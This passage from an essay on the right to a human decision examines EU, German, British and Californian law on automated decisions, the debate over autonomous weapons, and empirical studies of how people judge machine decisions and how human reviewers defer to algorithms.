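In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The officials responsible must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm reached its result. These requirements come close to the demand that somebody adopt the state's reason for treating a person as it does. They rule out some machine-learning models but allow the standard fine.

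If a firm relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A legislature that authorises automated decisions must lay down suitable safeguards, but the article doesn't require human intervention to be one of them. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, so a program that decides on disability benefits will usually need a law that serves a substantial public interest.

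Lawyers have also argued about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that somebody has to invoke, and *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) reviews the debate. If it is only a right, a firm may let software reject people until one of them objects, and many will never know there was anything to object to. Djeffal points out that this would tempt firms to break the rule and hope that nobody objects. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) notes that the EU's board of national regulators reads the article as a prohibition, so a firm needs an exception before it uses the software. A Kantian should prefer that reading, because a person whom nobody considered has been wronged whether or not he complains.

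### Scores and explanations in the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the EU settled the dispute in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender made the decisions.

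The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court reasoned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in the law, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not have to. It also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) calls it a "qualified prohibition" and argues that transparency about the system is essential to satisfying it.

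The Wisconsin court was satisfied that Loomis's judge had considered other information besides his risk score. The European judges asked how much the lender's decision depended on the score. The European test is the better way to establish who decided, since a person can look at a whole file and still follow the score. It also bears on Workday's claim to be a software vendor that made none of the decisions. If employers in Europe drew strongly on such a vendor's rankings, the vendor might count as making the decisions under Article 22, although the European case was about credit.

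The ruling has an odd consequence for a loan applicant who wants a person to consider her case. If SCHUFA made the decision, SCHUFA must provide the human intervention. One of its employees could review her score without having any say over whether she gets the loan, and perhaps nobody would review the loan decision itself.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on the refusal of a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month. A phone company in Austria had turned down a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that CK's credit was not good enough. CK wanted to know how the assessment had reached that result. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Court had to say what that means.

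The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two interests. Loomis did not get even this review, because Northpointe kept its weights secret from the judges as well as from him.

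An explanation of this kind helps someone who suspects a mistake or thinks the reason for the decision was a bad one. It does not help the claimant who accepts the refusal but still objects that no person decided her case, because a company can explain a decision that only a machine made.

### The object formula

German constitutional law has a more direct link to Kant. The Basic Law begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig wrote that dignity is violated when a particular human being is degraded to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The phrase "replaceable quantity" recalls Kant's distinction between dignity and price. Courts and scholars call Dürig's test the object formula.

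In 1969, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on the Kantian rule against treating people as mere objects in a case about personal data. A woman had refused to answer questions about her holidays in the microcensus, a compulsory household survey, and the authorities had fined her. The judges said that the state may not compel a person to have his whole personality registered and catalogued, even for anonymous statistics, because that would treat him like a thing to be inventoried. But they upheld the law behind the survey, since questions about holidays did not reach the most private part of her life. The reasoning did not depend on machines, so a state that recorded whole personalities on index cards would break the same rule.

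In a 1970 case about secret wiretapping, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court warned that the formula against treating a person as a mere object can only indicate a direction, because people are often mere objects of circumstances and of the law they must obey. The Court held that a violation requires treatment that calls into question a person's status as a subject or shows contempt for their worth as a person. By that standard, it is hard to condemn every automated refusal. An official who tells a claimant that she doesn't meet the conditions is applying the same law to her as to everyone else, and it isn't obvious that using a program to do this shows contempt.

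The same court applied the formula to killing in February 2006. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany had passed an Aviation Security Act that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon against people on the ground. The judges struck down this power because using it would treat the passengers and crew as mere objects of an operation to save others. To the judges, it made no difference that these people would probably die within minutes anyway, or that more people might die on the ground. They also dismissed as an unrealistic fiction the idea that anyone who boards a plane implicitly agrees to being shot down in such a case.

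Orwat and colleagues apply the formula to automated decisions. The two cases do not show that reducing people to data is the same wrong as killing them by machine, though a campaigner could cite them together to argue this. Under the Aviation Security Act, the defence minister or another member of the government standing in for him had to give the order. Even if he had agonised over every passenger, the judges would still have struck the power down, because they objected to killing the passengers to save other people.

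The ruling on the hijackers is more useful to the objector. If only the attackers were on board, the judges said, shooting the plane down would not treat them as objects. They could save themselves by giving up the attack, and holding them responsible for what they had freely chosen to do respects them as subjects. So on the German view, a state can respect someone even while killing him, provided it is responding to his own conduct. An objector might argue that only a person can hold someone responsible, and that a machine which shot down the same hijackers would be removing an obstacle. This extends Duff's point about censure from sentencing to killing, though it suits hijackers and burglars better than ordinary soldiers. The judges didn't have to decide whether the argument was right, because the statute left the order to a minister.

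### Consent, contracts and dignity

The exceptions in Article 22 are hard to reconcile with Kant's view that dignity has no price, because European legislators were willing to trade away the right to a human decision. A bank may let a computer alone refuse a loan because the contract requires it, or because the customer ticked a box to consent. Kant wanted courts to reject even a trade that would save a life, such as a proposal by doctors to spare a condemned man in exchange for experiments on him.

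A defender of the law can reply that consent often makes the difference between using someone and using him *merely* as a means. A man who wants to rent a car at midnight may be glad to get an instant decision, since he and the firm both want to avoid a wait. This reply works if people may properly provide and accept a machine's decision, as they do a waiter's service. But if the decision treats him as less than a person, his consent shouldn't make it permissible, just as it wouldn't make enslaving him permissible. By allowing automated decisions with consent, the legislator treated them as a risk to manage rather than a violation of dignity.

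The customer's consent only lets the machine decide first. He can still bring his case before a person afterwards, and he keeps this right to human intervention even if he agrees to give it up. This rule is closer to Susienka's position, which leaves room for people who prefer a machine.

A separate EU directive, also from 2016, covers criminal justice. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person, unless legislation authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. It has no exception for consent or contract, so European law is in this respect strictest in criminal justice, where the Kantian objection is also strongest. A burglar cannot agree to be sentenced by a machine in return for a quicker hearing, although a job applicant can agree to be rejected by one.

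| Case | May a machine decide alone under EU law? |
|---|---|
| **The combatant** | EU data protection law and the AI Act don't govern the decision |
| **The offender** | Only if legislation authorises it, with a right to human intervention |
| **The claimant** | Usually only if legislation authorises it, with suitable safeguards |
| **The applicant** | If it is necessary for the contract or she explicitly consents, with a right to human intervention |

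The gap at the top of the table reflects who has the power to legislate, not a judgement that killing matters less. The GDPR doesn't apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, or to the common foreign and security policy. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble states that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. The gap therefore gives little support to either side of the moral dispute.

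### The law in late 2026

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on his profile or personality traits. The preamble's reason, which Susienka would recognise, is that people should always be judged on their actual behaviour. The ban doesn't cover systems that help a person assess someone's involvement in a crime on the basis of objective, verifiable facts. It also doesn't cover a police officer who makes the same prediction from a hunch, although the legislators' objection to judging people on these grounds applies to him too.

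Article 14 of the AI Act deals more directly with who decides. It requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, benefits and courts, to design them so that people can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. This duty makes oversight possible but does not give the claimant a right to have somebody consider her. The preamble adds that the final decision in court must remain "a human-driven activity". *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that both laws say too little about the quality of human oversight.

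The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) reports that the amending law was adopted on 29 June. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) gives the new dates, which both EU institutions had backed, as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

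Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that harms them. It is outside the chapter on high-risk duties, so its starting date was August 2026. But it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which are in the postponed chapter, so it may be of little use before December 2027.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 itself, replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which firms may make them. A firm could rely on the contract exception even if a person could make the same decision. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation would become lawful simply because a business model depends on it. She has a point, since a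 firm that designs its service without staff can always claim that it needs automation. But under the present wording a bank may have to explain why a clerk couldn't have checked each of its small loans, which is a heavy burden when only ten euros a month is at stake.

Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), so the old Article 22 still applies.

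Britain has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 from 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. A firm may now generally let a computer decide, unless it uses sensitive data, but it must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The new section, *Automated individual decision-making*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A British applicant can thus still claim a human review, but no longer a human decision in the first instance. She has lost little if later review can cure the complaint that nobody considered her, but the delay matters a good deal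 to someone who can't wait, such as a tenant whose benefit stops.

The Council of Europe's Convention 108 sets a weaker standard for a larger group of countries. Its revised version, Convention 108+, gives a person the right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This protects the right to a hearing but doesn't require a human to consider those views, so having a language model read the person's letter might satisfy it. The revision needs 38 ratifications to take effect and had not reached that number by early 2025.

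In the United States, California's "No Robo Bosses Act", signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result from the underlying data or other evidence, and the employer may not use the result if that person cannot do so. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the Act does not define "primarily relies". This resembles the uncertainty about how strongly a lender must draw on a score.

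The Californian law doesn't cover hiring. An earlier bill with the same name would have, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025 (*The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, National Law Review, 2026). *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he found it too broad and thought it burdened businesses using even harmless tools. Dismissal and hiring were therefore separated because of a concern about costs, not a theory of respect. Still, arguments about respect would draw the line in roughly the same place, because a firm that disciplines an employee judges what she did, and a firm that dismisses her has a relationship with her that it never had with an applicant.

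Weapons still have no comparable rule. The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which regulates arms such as mines and incendiary weapons, held a Review Conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026) explains that a single objection can block a decision there.

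The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Making the weapons reliable would remove the reason for the first ban but not the second, which is therefore closest to the Kantian objection. For now, no treaty gives combatants even the qualified legal claim to a human being's attention that applicants have in Europe.

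### Whether the right has failed

Huq doubted that a right to a human decision has any sound moral basis. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), the Oxford legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl objects instead that the right doesn't do what its supporters wanted. He considers the motives behind Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He would have the law stop protecting human decisions as such and protect human agency in other ways. People would be involved before, after and above the "loop" in which a system makes its decisions, and would have other legal means to shape and contest what it does.

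Involvement before the loop could mean consulting claimants or employees about a system before it is installed, and involvement above it could mean assessing the system's overall effects. Such measures might have stopped Robodebt, which the tribunal's rulings in individual cases failed to do. A person who examines one file at a time will find it hard to notice that the rule itself is wrong.

The charge about dignity is harder to assess. If dignity requires someone to give proper weight to the person affected, an official who glances at a screen and clicks "confirm" doesn't meet that requirement, and a law that accepts the click fails that person. It may even do harm by making the machine's decision look like the official's. The involvement of many officials and judges did not protect the Dutch parents. But if the rule fails because people evade it, that is a reason to enforce it better. Until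 the SCHUFA judgment, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply, firms could argue that a score wasn't a decision and that they didn't have to comply until somebody complained. There has been little time since then to judge the rule as the Court now reads it.

Measures above the loop also can't respond to an individual's circumstances. An impact assessment covers claimants in general, so it won't show that this burglar has lost the use of his legs, or that this mother couldn't send a document because she was in hospital. Consultation lets her representatives comment before the system starts, but it doesn't give her anyone to talk to. Adams-Prassl keeps a role for people after the loop, which might meet the need if they have the time and power to change the result. The dispute would then be mainly about when she may see a human being.

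Djeffal avoids part of the dispute by reading Article 22 as a duty to design the system to protect all of a person's rights and interests, with human intervention as one measure among several. His example is software that selects tax returns for a fraud check. Explaining its choices to taxpayers would teach some of them how to cheat, so independent oversight might protect people better than explanations. This seems right for a system that only selects files for checking. It is less convincing for the Michigan man whom a computer classified as a fraud, because even with good oversight of the system, no person would have made the accusation against him.

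Adams-Prassl's argument suggests keeping the right for fewer decisions and making it stricter. He objects to a *generalised* right, one that covers a phone contract as well as an accusation of dishonesty. The French legislators of 1978 adopted a narrower one. They required human involvement in decisions that assess a person's conduct, and they barred judges from relying on automated processing at all when making such decisions.

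## What experiments and surveys show

A right to human review is worth having only if people lose something when a machine decides about them and a reviewer can restore it. Researchers have studied both points by asking people what they think of machines' decisions and by observing how reviewers behave when they check those decisions.

This research can't settle whether a machine's decision wrongs anyone, because people can feel slighted when nobody has wronged them and may feel nothing when someone has, as when a clerk secretly reads their letters. But feelings do count as evidence on one version of the objection. Sparrow thought that killing by robot is an insult partly by convention. If he is right, and people don't take a computer's refusal of a benefit as an insult, it probably isn't one.

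An experiment to test whether people object specifically to a computer making the decision would describe the same correct decision, with the same reasons, to all participants, and tell half that a person had made it and half that a computer had. It would include decisions that favour the people affected, since the complaint about a machine that checks benefit claims seems to vanish when the claim succeeds. It would also ask about respect, because people asked only about fairness may be thinking of accuracy.

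### Reduced to a percentage

Psychologists distinguish several things people care about in a decision besides whether it favors them. Distributive justice concerns who gets what, procedural justice concerns how the decision was made, and informational justice concerns whether it was explained honestly and thoroughly. Interactional justice, which is closest to the Kantian complaint, concerns whether the decision-makers treated the person with dignity and respect.

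*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) applied these categories to computers in three experiments, some in a laboratory and some online. Participants read stories in which a computer decided on a loan, a promotion or the price of car insurance, picked passengers to move off an overbooked flight, or froze a bank account on suspicion of money laundering. They also saw explanations in different styles, one of which listed the facts the computer had used and how far each had counted for or against the person.

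The participants seemed to judge the computers by the same standards of justice that people apply to human deciders. The style of explanation mattered mainly to those who could compare several styles. Participants raised concerns about dignity, arbitrariness and generalisation. But the thought that a computer had decided could ease a complaint as well as cause one, which fits Huq's suggestion that a machine may humiliate people less than an official does.

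A bank manager who reasons from statistics also reduces customers to percentages, so the phrase in the title is not necessarily an objection to having a computer decide. The experiments can't show whether participants would have minded the manager less, because a computer made the decision in every story.

Every story also ended badly for the person in it. Binns and colleagues chose bad outcomes partly because earlier research had found that people care more about procedure when they lose. That finding could help a Kantian explain why nobody complains when a program grants a benefit. People may not look closely at a procedure that has just favoured them, in which case a successful claimant's silence is weak evidence either way about whether anyone disrespected her.

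### What people want a person for

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five workshops held in late 2019, two in Germany and one each in Finland, Britain and the United States. Most of the researchers were from Google and the market research firm Ipsos. The twelve participants in each workshop were taught about AI for about an hour. They then discussed organisations that had to choose between systems for diagnosing strokes, scoring credit, screening job applicants or helping the police. The more accurate systems generally offered less explanation or less chance of appeal.

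Some participants said that making a decision without human involvement devalued the person it was about. A Finnish participant wanted someone to explain the decision with empathy, "not just the machine, which says 'You're bad'". That complaint is about a verdict on a person, like the finding of fraud in Michigan. For simpler matters, the participants were content with a machine. An American saw no need for an explanation when a camera catches someone running a red light, and a German didn't need a judge for a parking fine if the photograph was reliable.

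These participants separated the standard fine from harder judgements, much as a careful objector would. Whether a decision was mechanical or subjective was among the strongest influences on their views. The severity of the consequences also mattered, but it often wasn't the main consideration and didn't predict whether they would demand an explanation. This counts a little against the view that the objection covers whatever does grave harm. In the stroke case, where a life was at stake, participants often wanted the most accurate system, and one remarked that a good explanation is little consolation to someone in a casket. Others disagreed about grave cases, including a German participant who would never give AI full authority over anybody's health or liberty.

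Workshop participants also gave reasons for wanting a human that have little to do with respect. Two Americans described calling a credit card company at eleven and again at one, and getting different answers from different people. A few participants preferred a less accurate system because its decisions would be easier to overturn. Someone who wants what Woodruff and colleagues call "negotiability" hopes to get a different result by asking the decision-maker to go beyond the official criteria, for instance because a child's accident has left the family with huge medical bills.

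Some requests for flexibility are harder to classify. A British participant who worked in social housing was happy for a chatbot to tell tenants how to pay their rent, but thought a human should always deal with a tenant who says "I can't pay my rent because …". The tenant wants more time to pay, but she may also want somebody to hear her reason, even if the answer is going to be no.

One German participant said that if many employers used the same screening tool, it would make no difference whether someone sent a hundred applications or a thousand.

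Group discussions with sixty people can't show how common any of these views is, and the participants were mostly imagining decisions they had never faced. They thought of AI as rigid and unable to consider anything that wasn't on a checklist. That was a reasonable view of most systems in 2019, but a language model can now read a tenant's letter and write a sympathetic answer. Such a model might satisfy participants who objected because the machine would ignore their circumstances, but it would not satisfy those who objected because nobody would be listening. We can't tell from the workshops which objection they had, and people who had used language models for years might also have answered differently.

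### Questions and offers from language models

In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), a study of interviews in which a language model suggested follow-up questions, one participant called it "very impolite and disrespectful" for an AI to question a human being. The participant thought humans should question humans and AIs should question AIs. No decision about anyone was at stake. If many people felt this way, the objection would cover far more than sentences and benefit refusals, but one remark doesn't show that many do.

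The same participant pointed out that an interviewer who keeps glancing at the AI's suggestions may seem not to be paying attention. A benefits official who reads a recommendation on his screen while a claimant is talking has the same problem, and the claimant may feel that she is talking to nobody even though a human is deciding her case.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) comes closer to the ideal experiment, because it compares the same choice made by a person and by a machine. It uses two standard games about dividing money. In the dictator game, one player splits a sum and the second player has to accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. Participants judged how socially appropriate various moves were when made either by a person or by a language model acting on a person's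 behalf.

In the dictator game, people judged an unfair offer to be even less appropriate from the language model than from a person. Using the model therefore did not protect a person from blame, and may have increased it. The paper concludes that people are likely to object when someone delegates dividing money to a machine, but apparently not when someone delegates checking whether others have divided it fairly.

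People also thought it more appropriate to reject a *generous* offer if it came from a language model. This counts against the view that people mind machines only when they lose. One possible explanation is that rejecting a generous offer is rude when it comes from a person but offends nobody when it comes from a program. If so, a machine's offer lacks something that a person's gift has, just as a medal from an army's software lacked an officer's regard.

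But the games involve no judgement about the recipient, since the player who divides the money needn't know anything about her. They resemble automated sentencing only in that someone has handed a choice to a machine. An offer can also be socially inappropriate without being disrespectful. And because an unfair offer is already a bad outcome, people's harsher judgement of the machine doesn't show that they would object to one that divided the money fairly.

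### Killing by machine in nine countries

If killing is a special case, people should object more to automation when the machine kills. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) has survey data that can be used to check this. Ipsos carried out the survey for the paper between January and March 2026, with 1,000 internet users in each of nine places: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three involving lethal force and three not, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). In each group of three, the AI supplied analysis in one case, made recommendations during combat in another, and acted by itself in the third.

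Averaging the nine countries' mean ratings gives these figures:

| What the AI does | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyses** | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images: 5.27 | Identifies targets for future air strikes: 5.05 |
| **Recommends** | Suggests safe evacuation routes: 5.15 | Suggests options for attack: 4.92 |
| **Acts** | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications: 5.10 | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention: 4.51 |

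Even when people still make the decision, ratings are about 0.2 points lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. Moving from recommending to acting lowers the average rating by only 0.06 points for non-lethal uses, and in four countries the rating rises slightly. For lethal uses the average falls by 0.42 points, about seven times as much. In the United States, the fall is 0.16 points for non-lethal uses and 0.52 for lethal ones. The fall is larger for lethal uses in every country, and ranges for those uses from 0.22 points in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany. Jungherr and colleagues describe this pattern in the averages but don't report a separate statistical test for it.

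The public does not seem to object to every machine that acts by itself, since respondents did not mind the drones that jam radios. But the ratings fit equally well the view that people object to killing by machine and the view that they object when a machine singles someone out for grave treatment. The lethal uses in the survey are aimed at enemy forces, whereas none of the non-lethal uses picks out a person and does something to him. A question about a machine that catches soldiers in nets, or one that sets prison sentences, would help to separate the two views.

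The wording may also explain part of the gap. The phrase "without human intervention" appears only in the description of the lethal system that acts. The jamming drones are described as controlled by an AI system, and some respondents may have imagined an officer supervising it.

Those who rated the uses may also have been more accepting than the general public. Respondents could say they were unable to assess a use, and in France 28.5% gave this or a similar answer for all six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People with stronger moral objections to lethal machines were more likely to rate none of the six. The averages therefore probably leave out some of the people most likely to hold the Kantian objection.

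### A principle and its application

Jungherr and colleagues also asked respondents whether they agreed that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was above 6 in the United States and all six European countries, 5.71 in Taiwan and 5.49 in China. Yet the average rating of the weapon that destroys enemy units by itself fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. In Spain, the principle averaged 6.09 and the weapon 4.87.

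Taken literally, these answers are hard to reconcile, because a weapon that destroys enemy units without human intervention makes decisions about life and death. Perhaps respondents thought that "human control" includes the commander who switches the weapon on. Or perhaps, because the question described a *defence* system, they pictured it protecting their own soldiers from an attack. Either reading is largely consistent with the principle. But people may also agree readily with a principle when they have to give nothing up for it, then weigh it against other things when they think about a battle. The principle would then be a strong reason that can be outweighed, of the kind Purves and colleagues defend, and not dignity in Kant's sense.

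The survey gives some support to the weighing. Moral opposition to lethal machines made almost no difference to people's average rating of all six uses, though people one standard deviation more opposed rated the autonomous weapon about 0.17 points lower. But people one standard deviation more convinced that AI benefits society rated the weapon about 0.74 points higher. The questions about benefits were unrelated to war and covered, for instance, whether AI would expand the economy and help governments plan.

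If killing by robot is an insult partly by convention, the objection to it could weaken over time. People who come to like AI in everyday life might stop seeing killing by robot as an insult, and on Sparrow's view it might then stop being one. Many critics of autonomous weapons will see this as a flaw in resting the case on convention. A single survey can show that opinions about everyday AI and killing by robot are correlated, but not that anyone's opinion has changed or will change.

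People may give the weapon a low rating for reasons other than the Kantian objection. Jungherr and colleagues cite earlier research in which some opponents of autonomous weapons objected to leaving humans out, while others' views depended on how well the weapons would work. Someone who only fears that the system will destroy a school bus also has a strong reason to give it a 1.

### People who check machines

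*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions that a computer makes alone, fourteen emphasised that an official keeps discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that most people can't provide the oversight the policies require.

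People who oversee algorithms err both by trusting them too much and by overruling them badly. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. They were often harsher to black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score. Green reports an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who used a child welfare tool managed to override many of its errors.

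Most of the evidence that Green collects shows that human review is a poor way to catch mistakes. That matters a great deal to the people affected, but the Kantian asked for review on other grounds. For example, a black defendant whom a judge detains against the algorithm's advice has had a human decision and is worse off for it. His complaint is about bias, and it leaves open whether the judge also gave him something that the algorithm couldn't.

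Some of the evidence does bear on those grounds. Green cites research in which automation weakened operators' sense of control, responsibility and moral agency. If that happens to a judge who uses a sentencing model, he may not bear the moral weight of the sentence in the way Susienka requires, even if he has full power to reject the model's figure. Green also cites an old finding that people's skills deteriorate once a machine does part of their work, as Saxon feared would happen to commanders. It is uncertain how far either result applies to judges, since a judge who speaks to the defendant in open court has more to remind him of what he is doing than the operator of an automated system has.

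Green accepts that individual justice needs human judgement where a decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis. But he opposes treating a human reviewer as enough to make a doubtful algorithm acceptable. He thinks an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that its reviewers can really oversee it, and then get public approval. This would help future claimants more than the person whose case is already being decided.

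### The reviewers in Zurich

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested a reviewer's work directly. Their 292 participants, mostly young and more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, had to predict how well real American high school students had done in a mathematics test. They saw a short profile of each student, with facts such as race, favourite subject and the family's social and economic position. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. The two estimates for any student hardly differed. Some participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could change it.

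Participants who couldn't change the model's estimate still preferred it 66% of the time, compared with 73% for those who could. Those who could change the estimate did so in 63% of cases, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw, but on average they made it slightly worse. Predictions missed by 18.0 percentile points when participants could change them and by 17.4 when they couldn't. Participants who could make changes were still more confident in their predictions.

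They also helped least with the estimates that had the largest errors, where a reviewer should help most. They changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and made smaller changes to them. When they changed an estimate, they changed it less if it came from the model than if it came from a person, although the numbers were nearly the same. This suggests that they deferred somewhat to the model.

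The loss of accuracy is small, and the experiment left out much of what makes review worthwhile. Participants had only the profile that the model used. A student whose result was far from the estimate was probably unusual in some way the profile didn't show, so participants couldn't spot her. A parole board, by contrast, can meet the prisoner. Sele and Chugunova point out that experts might do better than their participants, but also that real systems may use more information than any reviewer can absorb, which would make the reviewer's task harder.

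The preference for the model also needs careful interpretation, because the people who chose it weren't the people being judged. They wanted accurate predictions because they could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for one. A manager may likewise prefer a screening tool to a colleague's opinion without wanting a tool to screen her own application. When asked about decisions that may affect a human being, the same participants gave an average of 75 out of 100 for how often a person should stay involved, and over 30% of them answered 100.

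The Zurich researchers did not measure respect, and accuracy is no substitute for it. A participant who guessed a student's score exactly would still have judged her by her race and her family's position, without meeting her. She might have felt that he took her seriously if he had talked with her for an hour, even if his guess was then ten points out.

### Agreement and authorship

Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a finding that its users agree with it 96.8% of the time, even though only 18% of the inmates it flags go on to reoffend. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with their risk assessments about three times as often as RisCanvi's users do.

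A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the staff have stopped thinking, since many of the predictions may be that an inmate *won't* reoffend, and the staff may be right to accept those. But the procedure makes it easy not to think. The system gives its assessment first, and the official then presses a button to confirm or change it, without ever having to state a judgement of his own. If he had to write down his view of the inmate before seeing the prediction, somebody would at least have considered the man, even if the official then changed his mind. Such a rule might be worth having on Kantian grounds even if it didn't improve the predictions.

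Language models may make deference harder to recognise, because they supply reasons that a reviewer can adopt. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared people who made moral decisions after seeing other people's views, an AI model's answers, or an AI model's answers with its reasoning. Those who saw only the AI's answers tended to dismiss them, and one participant claimed to be "unquestionably superior to AI". The model's reasoning had much more influence. People who followed it still felt that the decision was theirs, and one said "the authorship was mine".

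They may have been right, since someone who accepts a good argument has made up his own mind, whoever the argument came from. A judge who thinks about the burglar and finds a model's case for three years convincing could likewise endorse the sentence himself, as Susienka demands. But he might feel that the sentence was just as much his own if he had only gone along with a fluent argument, so he can't tell from the feeling whether he made up his own mind. The paper also found that the model's reasoning moved people from an emotional response towards a more analytic one. Anyone who wants consistent sentences will probably welcome that, but Susienka, who thinks we should feel something about a life-changing decision, has some reason to worry.

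Researchers could test how independently judges decide when they endorse a model's proposed sentence by giving many judges the same file, with the model proposing three years to some and five years to others. If the sentences followed the proposals, the judges would be deciding less than they thought, whereas if the proposals made no difference, the judges would be independent of the model. However, a judge could also pass this test by giving every burglar three years without considering them individually.
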